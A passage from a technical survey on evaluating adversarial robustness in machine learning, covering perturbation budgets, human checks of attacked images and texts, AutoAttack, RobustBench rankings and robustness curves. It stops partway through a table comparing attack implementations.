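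A model that scores well at such a limit has learned to ignore changes that matter. The researchers demonstrated this with the defence that had been correctly proved 87% accurate at 0.4, as judged by the original labels. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by program and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are close to the shares of images whose label had not changed, 63% and 12%, as one would expect from a model that almost always keeps its original answer.

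Choosing a better norm cannot remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues show that if a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could use it to label any new image correctly by its nearest neighbour. Designing such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Their ImageNet examples give less reason to doubt the usual limits. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, more than six times the usual budget of 3.0. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size left the bird recognizable. They still expected the conflict to appear on harder image tasks once researchers could train strongly robust models for those tasks.

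#### People against attacked photographs

By 2024, CIFAR-10 models were robust enough for researchers to test this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong.

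The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the successful attacks and 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

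This is direct evidence that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, but the estimate is rough. There were only three labellers, all members of the team. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled over a tenth of the unaltered ones. The images are tiny, and those the network failed on are likely to include the hardest. Perhaps a third of the human errors would have happened without an attack.

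But the problem may well be larger than 7%, because AutoAttack was optimized to fool the network and produced images that confused people only as a side effect. A search aimed at people, like the one on MNIST, would probably find more. The share will also depend on the model, because earlier work that the study cites found that attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that look meaningful to people.

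Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The correction is reasonable but slightly favors the network, because an image whose successful attack was invalid may have other versions within the limit that fool the network but that people would still label correctly. Nobody searched for those versions.

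### Visible changes and perceptual measures

Many papers justify 8/255 on the grounds that people can't see the change. This is a different requirement from keeping the label, because a photograph of a horse still shows a horse after faint but visible speckles are added.

Researchers who judged by eye have set generous limits. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) inspected attacked CIFAR-10 images, found the change barely detectable at 16 levels, and considered the class lost beyond 30. Trials with volunteers suggest that smaller changes are visible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at spotting attacks with a small ε but much better at spotting larger ones. The paper concludes that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks.

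Recent papers also use software to measure how visible a perturbation is. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and it is 0 for identical images. SSIM compares their local structure and is 1 for identical images. The figures below come from *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacked models that answer questions about pictures.

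| Change | Source | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 2026 study | 0.006 | – |
| attack at 8/255 | 2026 study | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| cropping two pixels and resizing | 2026 study | 0.074 | – |
| attack at 8/255 | RAID | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| attack at 16/255 | RAID | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| attack at 32/255 | RAID | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack at 8/255 changes the picture about as much as a slight crop does. Neither paper calls its changes invisible. The 2026 study reports that people can see some of them on close inspection, and *RAID* points out that a low LPIPS value indicates low measured distortion but cannot establish what a person would notice.

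The crop is an awkward case for the ℓ∞ norm. Hardly anyone would object to losing two pixels at the edge of a photograph, but resizing the cropped image shifts every outline slightly, which can change a colour value beside a sharp outline by far more than eight levels. A test with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 excludes such a change but includes some that turn a horse into another animal.

Visibility also varies within a picture, since speckles stand out against a clear sky and disappear in grass. A single ε for the whole image is therefore too loose for the sky and may be too strict for the grass. *VIP* (2025), which uses attacks to hide parts of an image from a vision-language model, found that its attack gave better-looking images with no fixed limit than with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. This finding comes from one method and a large limit, so it does not show that a fixed budget of 8/255 would do worse.

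### What an attacker can do

In a security test, whether people can see a change matters only if someone will look at the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences had studied abstract games unconnected with any particular security problem. Some attackers may need a change nobody can see. Others only need to keep the content recognisable or avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything they like. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone does not have to start from a photograph of the owner and alter it slightly.

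Malware needs a different kind of limit. Suppose a detector describes a program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a certain system function. An attacker can usually add calls that do nothing, but removing one that the program needs would stop it from working. An ℓ0 limit of 20 changed features would forbid adding 21 harmless calls, which takes almost no effort, and would allow removing a necessary one. A better rule allows any number of additions and permits removals only if the altered program still does its damage, which a tester can check by running it in an isolated environment.

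Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker may not control the features directly. An image classifier receives more or less the raw pixels, whereas a malware detector computes its features from a file. A tester who alters those features directly may produce a combination that no real program has.

The 2025 study of volunteers argues that small changes pose a greater risk than visible ones where people monitor a system, because an operator who sees strange speckles can at least work out why the model failed. This is a sensible basis for setting a budget in, for example, a hospital where a radiologist looks at every scan, but it does not apply to a content filter that processes millions of uploads without human review.

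When a real attacker exists, the best basis for a budget is the domain, but setting a budget this way takes work and has to be redone for each use. It can also be hard to tell a realistic attacker from an imaginable one. Altered road signs are a popular example, but Carlini and colleagues say that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

### Keeping results comparable

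Researchers also use the customary values because others do, which makes results easier to compare. They cannot rank a defence with 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 against one with 50% at 8/255 without a further test. Testing both at 8/255 at least compares them on the same task. A shared value also makes errors easier to spot. Carlini, for example, noticed that the Sabre paper reported an accuracy for an older defence that was far below the established figure.

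Using the same budget everywhere makes results comparable, but it is no evidence that the budget suits a particular application. The developer of a medical classifier cannot assume that a faulty scanner or a fraudulent clinic would change pixel values by eight levels just because 8/255 is popular. Models may also be tuned to the customary budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at 0.3 and found that its accuracy fell sharply just above that value, so the accuracy at 0.3 would have been of little use to a buyer whose attackers could reach 0.35. The ranking of models can also change with ε, as the robustness curves discussed later show.

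Even the customary budgets vary between papers. Yang and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical MNIST limit, a third of the value in the table above, and their limit of 0.005 for a reduced ImageNet is about a third of 4/255. It is therefore worth checking the limits before comparing two "standard" results.

A tester can usually meet both needs by reporting one result at the customary limit, for comparison with earlier work, and another at a limit chosen for the application. Running the second attack takes more computing time but requires no new method.

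### Thresholds for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of eight colour levels. Replacing one word can preserve or reverse a sentence's meaning, so counting the changed words is not enough. The TextAttack library, described in the comparison of toolkits, can limit changes with similarity thresholds instead of ε.

The transformation (such as swapping words for synonyms) and the constraints together define which texts the attacker may use, so they make up the perturbation budget. The search method and any cap on queries belong to the search budget, and the goal function only defines what counts as a successful attack.

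Most constraints on meaning compare lists of numbers, called embeddings, that a language model computes for words or sentences. If u is the embedding of the original and v that of the altered text, the usual measure is the cosine similarity

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The attack accepts a change only if s is at least some threshold τ. Raising τ makes the budget smaller, just as lowering ε does for images. Grammar can work in a similar way, with a checking program that rejects a text containing more errors than the original.

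A small change in the similarity threshold can greatly affect the number of texts an attack can produce. Suppose an attack can replace any of five words in a sentence and has ten candidates for each. Each word can also stay unchanged, so there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible texts. If a stricter threshold leaves only two candidates per word, there are 3⁵ = 243.

The similarity score can be high even when two texts differ in meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so embeddings learned from those sentences may place them close together. In a long review, replacing the one word that expresses the reviewer's opinion may also barely change the embedding of the whole text. With ℓ∞, the tester at least knows exactly which changes the limit allows, even if some of them are unsuitable. A similarity threshold of 0.9 is meaningful only if the tester also names the embedding model, because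 different models can give the same pair of texts different scores.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had human readers check the results of two well-known synonym attacks. The altered texts often did not keep the original meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers used the readers' judgements to set stricter thresholds for similarity and grammar, attack success fell by more than 70 percentage points.

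Much of the earlier success had therefore come from texts that should not have counted. The lower success rate does not show that the models were robust, because the stricter attack only swapped synonyms and had far fewer texts to choose from. A person rewriting the sentence freely might find a version that keeps the meaning and fools the model, so the rate is only a lower bound on how often such a version exists.

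Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) met the same problem on a larger scale when they built *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), a robustness benchmark based on a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. They applied 14 attack methods and had people check the results. About 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators too, so they filtered the examples before building the benchmark.

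If that share held for an attack that reported 80% success, the attack would have found a valid harmful version of only about 8% of the original texts. Bartoldson and colleagues found that 28% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were invalid. The two groups used different rules for validity, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that testers should trust an unchecked success rate much less for text than for images.

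### A procedure for setting the limit

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to think carefully about any norm limit and justify it, but they don't prescribe a method. The studies above suggest the following procedure, which works for images and, with similarity thresholds in place of ε, for text.

1. Write down the purpose of the test. For a security test, describe a real attacker and list what that attacker can change and must preserve. For a test of reliability, list the disturbances the system will meet. For a comparison between methods, find out which norm and limit the earlier papers actually used.

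2. Choose several candidate limits, including the customary one if it exists. On CIFAR-10 these might be 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. For text, vary the similarity threshold and keep the model that computes it fixed.

3. Make altered inputs at each limit in two ways. Run a strong attack on the most robust model available, since attacks on weak models may produce only harmless-looking noise. Then try to change the true label deliberately, by moving inputs towards examples of another class or by asking people to edit them.

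4. Have people outside the team label the results. Mix in unaltered inputs, keep the labellers from knowing which is which, and let them answer "unclear". Several people should see each input. The unaltered inputs reveal how many mistakes the labellers make anyway, which the tester needs in order to estimate the effect of the attack.

5. Decide beforehand what share of changed labels is acceptable, and check enough inputs to measure it. If none of 60 inputs changes its label, the true share could still be as high as 5% with 95% confidence. With none in 300, the upper limit is about 1%. If 8 in 200 change, the share is 4%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

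6. Use the largest candidate that passes and that the attacker could plausibly reach. If the attacker can go further than people's labels survive, as with malware, replace the size limit with a direct check that the input still does what the attacker needs. Fix the choice before testing the model, so that nobody can pick the limit that gives the best score.

7. After the test, have people check a random sample of the inputs on which the model failed. Suppose a model withstands the attack on 700 of 1,000 images and people find that a fifth of the 300 failures are invalid. Continue the search on those 60 images for a valid failure. If it finds one for 25 of them, robust accuracy is at most 735 out of 1,000, or 73.5%. Publish this figure next to the uncorrected 70%, together with the norm, the limit or thresholds, and the number of inputs that people checked.

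## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed set of attacks at a fixed budget

Many published defences looked robust only because their designers had set up the attacks badly. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a program meant to need no setup. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers at the customary perturbation budgets, so all classifiers in a ranking face the same attacks at the same budget.

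### The four attacks

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets PGD's step size automatically. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

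Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the networks where it lost had masked gradients, and very long steps worked best on those.

The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A network gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For the correct class y,

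cross-entropy = −log p_y, where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

When p_y is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is very close to zero. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the two wrong classes have 3 and 1. Then p_y is about 0.87, and the attack has a usable gradient. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 100, they become 500, 300 and 100. The network's decisions stay the same, but p_y differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds that difference to zero, so the computed gradient is zero.

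The second version uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem. If z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, z₍₂₎ the second largest and so on,

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

In the example, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 after it. The factor of 100 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding the same number to every logit also does not change the loss, since the formula contains only differences. The loss is positive only when the network chooses a wrong class.

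AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise one wrong class t above the correct one:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

It runs this attack against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat to find a nearby point on the other side. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than a loss, so it can work when attacks that use cross-entropy fail.

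The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. Masked gradients do not affect it directly, though it is usually weaker than the other attacks when the gradients are informative.

The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on five networks, for images altered within the ℓ∞ budget.

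| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
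| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The cross-entropy attack fails on the first network because its logits are so large that the gradient vanishes for almost every colour value. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the k-Winners-Take-All network, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Square does well there because it doesn't use the gradient, which is deliberately jagged. The DLR attack is the most dependable. Across the 49 networks without random components, it was always less than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack. The largest gaps were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

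### Counting survivors image by image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly before any attack. It still classifies images 1 to 6 correctly under attack A, and images 5 to 10 under attack B. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack, and so is the average, but only images 5 and 6 are classified correctly under both, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%.

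If the two groups of survivors had shared five images instead of two, each attack would still have given 60%, but the combined figure would have been 50%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists reporting average results over several attacks among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues start with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which a network classifies 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of them, and APGD with DLR breaks one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 images (52%) correctly classified. An image that no attack in the full test breaks goes through 1,900 gradient steps (100 for cross-entropy and 900 each for DLR and FAB) and up to 5,000 queries.

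Combining attacks often lowers the score less than in the ten-image example. On a network trained with extra unlabelled images, accuracy was 59.54% under DLR alone and 59.53% under all four attacks, a difference of one image in 10,000. The other three attacks are useful mainly for the occasional network on which DLR does badly.

### Fifty published models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 networks without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The figure was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception was a network whose designers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation.

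The researchers also ran nine tests on networks with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step in three tests and used the ordinary attacks in the other six, because the randomness had little influence there. Accuracy fell in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

Most of the other networks lost less than seven points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to sampling, because several papers used only part of the test set. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way. But sampling error alone would raise some scores and lower others, and nearly all of them fell.

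The results also changed which methods looked best. These figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| PGD-style training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| PGD training (2017) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

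Based on the original papers, the 2017 method would rank last of the five, but under AutoAttack it beats three of the four newer ones. Discovering this didn't require designing a new attack, which is the best argument for a standard test.

For a few networks, a mathematical proof limits how far AutoAttack's result can be from the true robust accuracy. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and scores 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true value lies between the two. A CIFAR-10 network has a proven minimum of 32.24% and scores 32.64%. However, developers trained both networks to be easy to verify, which may also make them easier to attack well. *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that for most other networks, AutoAttack doesn't indicate how far its result is from the true value.

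### Which defences RobustBench accepts

RobustBench began in 2020 as an extension of a leaderboard for AutoAttack results. It ranks networks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on CIFAR-10 and under an ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet, and has separate rankings for blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence from the attack rankings because they know of no standard test that works reliably on them.

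- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient-free attacks still work on these but are usually weaker, and a tester has to adapt BPDA to each defence.
- Networks that make random choices while classifying. Averaging gradients often helps but is not always enough, and the same image can get different labels in different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
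- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that calculation is very difficult or very expensive, and testers usually need a loss designed by hand.

These rules would have kept out several of the defences that later failed under adaptive attacks. They also exclude some good ideas, such as randomized smoothing, which can come with a mathematical guarantee. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test.

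Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. A developer who has not yet shared the network can get a temporary entry, which the maintainers mark as unverified and may later remove.

### Leading results

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255. By April 2026, the leader had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues presented this network in 2024, having trained it with 300 million artificially generated images.

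In June 2024, the MeanSparse paper reported 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, compared with 59.56% for the previous leader. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget in 2020 scored 27.6%.

There has been no new CIFAR-10 record since 2024, possibly because the leaderboard is out of date. Its newest entries are from 2024, and when Ecosyste.ms checked in August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 31 March. Someone may have published a more robust network that the list does not include.

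### When a fixed attack overrates a defence

Once developers know which attacks a benchmark uses, they can tune their networks to withstand those attacks. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a team that tries twenty designs and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to choose designs that AutoAttack happens to be weak against.

RobustBench therefore has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", for lower figures from other attacks. In the most revealing cases, researchers added a new component to an already robust network. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. The other is a neural ODE, a block defined by a differential equation. The result on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, comes from a separate RobustBench ranking.

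| Added component | AutoAttack, without it | AutoAttack, with it | Best known, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| neural ODE on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced accuracy below that of the network without it. For MeanSparse, testers combined APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, they computed altered images on the original network and tried them on the modified one. AutoAttack doesn't include this kind of transfer attack, though running one takes little extra work when the original network is available. MeanSparse's ImageNet record was also measured with AutoAttack, so its 0.08-point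 lead is weak evidence of an improvement.

On the CIFAR-10 list, other attacks have lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by more than two points for only four of the 98 defended networks, but two of those four are in the top ten. It is also unclear how many of the other 94 anyone has seriously tried to break.

AutoAttack now flags a result if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. In the k-Winners-Take-All case, Square lowered it by more than 10 points, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell again, from 18.50% to 7.40%. The flag cannot reveal a problem when Square and the gradient attacks all miss the same images.

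A fixed search can also waste computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that learns good starting points for each defence and stops attacking images that seem too hard to break. It reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods on every one of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the steps on average.

### Are the altered images too easy to detect?

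Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They argue that a real system could include a detector, and that AutoAttack's images would rarely get past it. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into patterns of different fineness, then passes the strengths of these patterns to a simple classifier.

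An attack counts as successful only if it fools the network and evades the detector. The table gives the success rates for a detector that has access only to the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

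DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes an error. APGD uses more of the budget whenever that raises the loss, so it leaves larger traces. FAB also looks for small changes, but AutoAttack runs it only on images that neither version of APGD has broken, so it produces few of the final images. PGD is as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the objection applies to attacks that use the full budget in general.

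The experiment is less convincing as a criticism of RobustBench's rankings. Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks with ordinary training, which can usually be fooled by changes much smaller than 8/255. The smallest change that fools a robust network is larger, so the difference between the attacks would probably shrink. Lorenz and colleagues also did not try to fool the detector, which an adaptive attacker would do. Tramèr and colleagues used an adaptive attack to defeat the noise-based detector described earlier.

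The CIFAR-10 detector caught every AutoAttack image, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 8% of unaltered images, assuming the test contained equal numbers of both. At that rate, a service that receives a million unaltered images a day would get about 80,000 false alarms daily.

Lorenz and colleagues show that an attack's high success rate against an unprotected network can be a poor guide to how well it works against a whole system with other safeguards. They also found that AutoAttack was easier to detect in larger images, so results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

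### The maintainers on adaptive attacks

In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues, who maintain the project, call AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary" and say they want the best known robust accuracy for every network. They invite researchers to submit lower figures, especially for flagged entries, and have said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

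RobustBench's claims about its fixed test have become slightly more cautious. An early version of its website stated that robustness could be estimated accurately "without adaptive attacks" if the networks were restricted. In the later documentation, the wording is "mostly without adaptive attacks".

Croce and colleagues still prefer to begin with a standard test because adaptive tests take a lot of time and depend on volunteers. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied entirely on other researchers to test them, but Croce and colleagues found that too few did. RobustBench gives every accepted network one independent test, but its "best known" column still depends on other researchers to try further attacks. When the figure there matches the AutoAttack score, the network may have withstood many other attacks, or nobody may have tried any.

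## Robustness curves: measuring across all budgets

AutoAttack and RobustBench test each network at one reference budget. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, so readers can look up the accuracy at any budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves to replace results at a single ε, which it calls "point-wise" measures.

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model mislabel the input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model mislabels x already. The curve is

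R(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

This is the same robust accuracy as before, because a model withstands every change up to ε exactly when the smallest harmful change is larger than ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and never rises.

Measured robust accuracy sometimes rises with the budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an image classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The attack at the larger budget must have missed errors that the attack at the smaller one found. Testers can avoid this by keeping the smallest harmful change found for each image in any run.

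### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD searches for an error within a given ε, so drawing a curve with it takes a separate run for every budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for d(x), the size of the smallest change that causes an error, so one run gives a distance for each image, and those distances are enough to draw the whole curve. Since the attack may miss the smallest change, each distance is an upper bound on d(x), and the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

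*Adversarial Frontiers* introduces APGDmin, which adapts AutoAttack's APGD for this purpose. The attack first estimates the distance to the nearest error by treating the margin, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, as a linear function of the input. Under ℓ∞, a change of size ε lowers a margin M with gradient g by at most ε‖g‖₁, so the estimate is M/‖g‖₁. For a margin of 2 and a gradient whose absolute entries sum to 100, the estimate is 0.02, or about five colour levels. The attack then takes APGD steps within this radius. When a step produces an error, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest harmful change found so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius. The adjustments get smaller during the run.

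### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on two models finds these distances for ten images, in colour levels under ℓ∞:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Both models mislabel the first image without any attack. At ε = 8, eight of model A's distances are above 8, so it still classifies eight images correctly, while model B classifies five correctly. The curves meet at ε = 9, where both models score 50%, and model B scores higher from ε = 10 onward.

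| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 80% | 50% |
| robust accuracy at ε = 12 | 0% | 40% |
| median distance | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| area under the curve | 8.7 | 10.2 |

The median distance is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. It doesn't require choosing ε, but here it fails to distinguish two very different models.

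The area under the curve is the average distance. An image with a distance of 9 adds one tenth to the curve's height from ε = 0 to ε = 9, which adds 0.9 to the area. Summing over the images gives 87/10 = 8.7 for model A and 102/10 = 10.2 for model B.

A few very robust images can dominate this average. If image 10 needed a change of 100 levels in model B instead of 24, the median would stay at 9.5 but the area would rise to 17.8. Few people would recognise a small photograph after a change of 100 levels, so most of that increase would not matter in practice. A tester could count only the area up to ε = 8, which gives 7.1 for model A and 5.6 for model B and reverses their ranking. But the tester would then have to choose a cutoff, which is much like choosing a single ε.

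### Crossings in trained networks

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among CIFAR-10 networks published by other researchers. The table shows their error rates under PGD, converted to robust accuracy.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
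| adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255 but the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range commonly used for CIFAR-10, so researchers could honestly report either result. The networks had only two convolutional layers, and a stronger attack might change the budgets at which the curves cross. However, the 19-point gap at 8/255 is too wide to be sampling error.

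Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Testing at two or three values of ε therefore cannot rule out a different ranking at values in between. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range.

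A curve can also show that a developer has tuned a network to one budget. Two networks trained at ε = 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing pictures, had curves that bent near that value. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary to just over 0.1 away from many images, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection at larger budgets.

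### How good is the attack?

A curve is only as good as the attack that produced it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measure an attack's quality by comparing it with the best result from a large pool of attacks. For each image they take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found, and draw the curve that these distances give. The attack's optimality is

optimality = (a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

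Here a is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured up to ε₀. An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ leaves a flat curve of area a · ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1.

Suppose the distances for model B are the best in a pool. Then a · ε₀ = 0.9 × 24 = 21.6, and the area under the best curve is 10.2. An attack with an area of 12.5 has an optimality of (21.6 − 12.5)/(21.6 − 10.2), or about 80%.

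Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They averaged each implementation's optimality over five CIFAR-10 networks or four ImageNet networks. Each attack ran with its default settings and used at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a fixed ε, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

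The best attacks on CIFAR-10 came close to the pool's combined result. Targeted APGD scored 97.6% under ℓ∞, and σ-zero scored 98.4% under ℓ0. FGSM scored 62.9% under ℓ∞, even with ε chosen separately for each image. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks can still improve a test. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores:

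| APGD on | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | about 26% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | five random starts instead of one |
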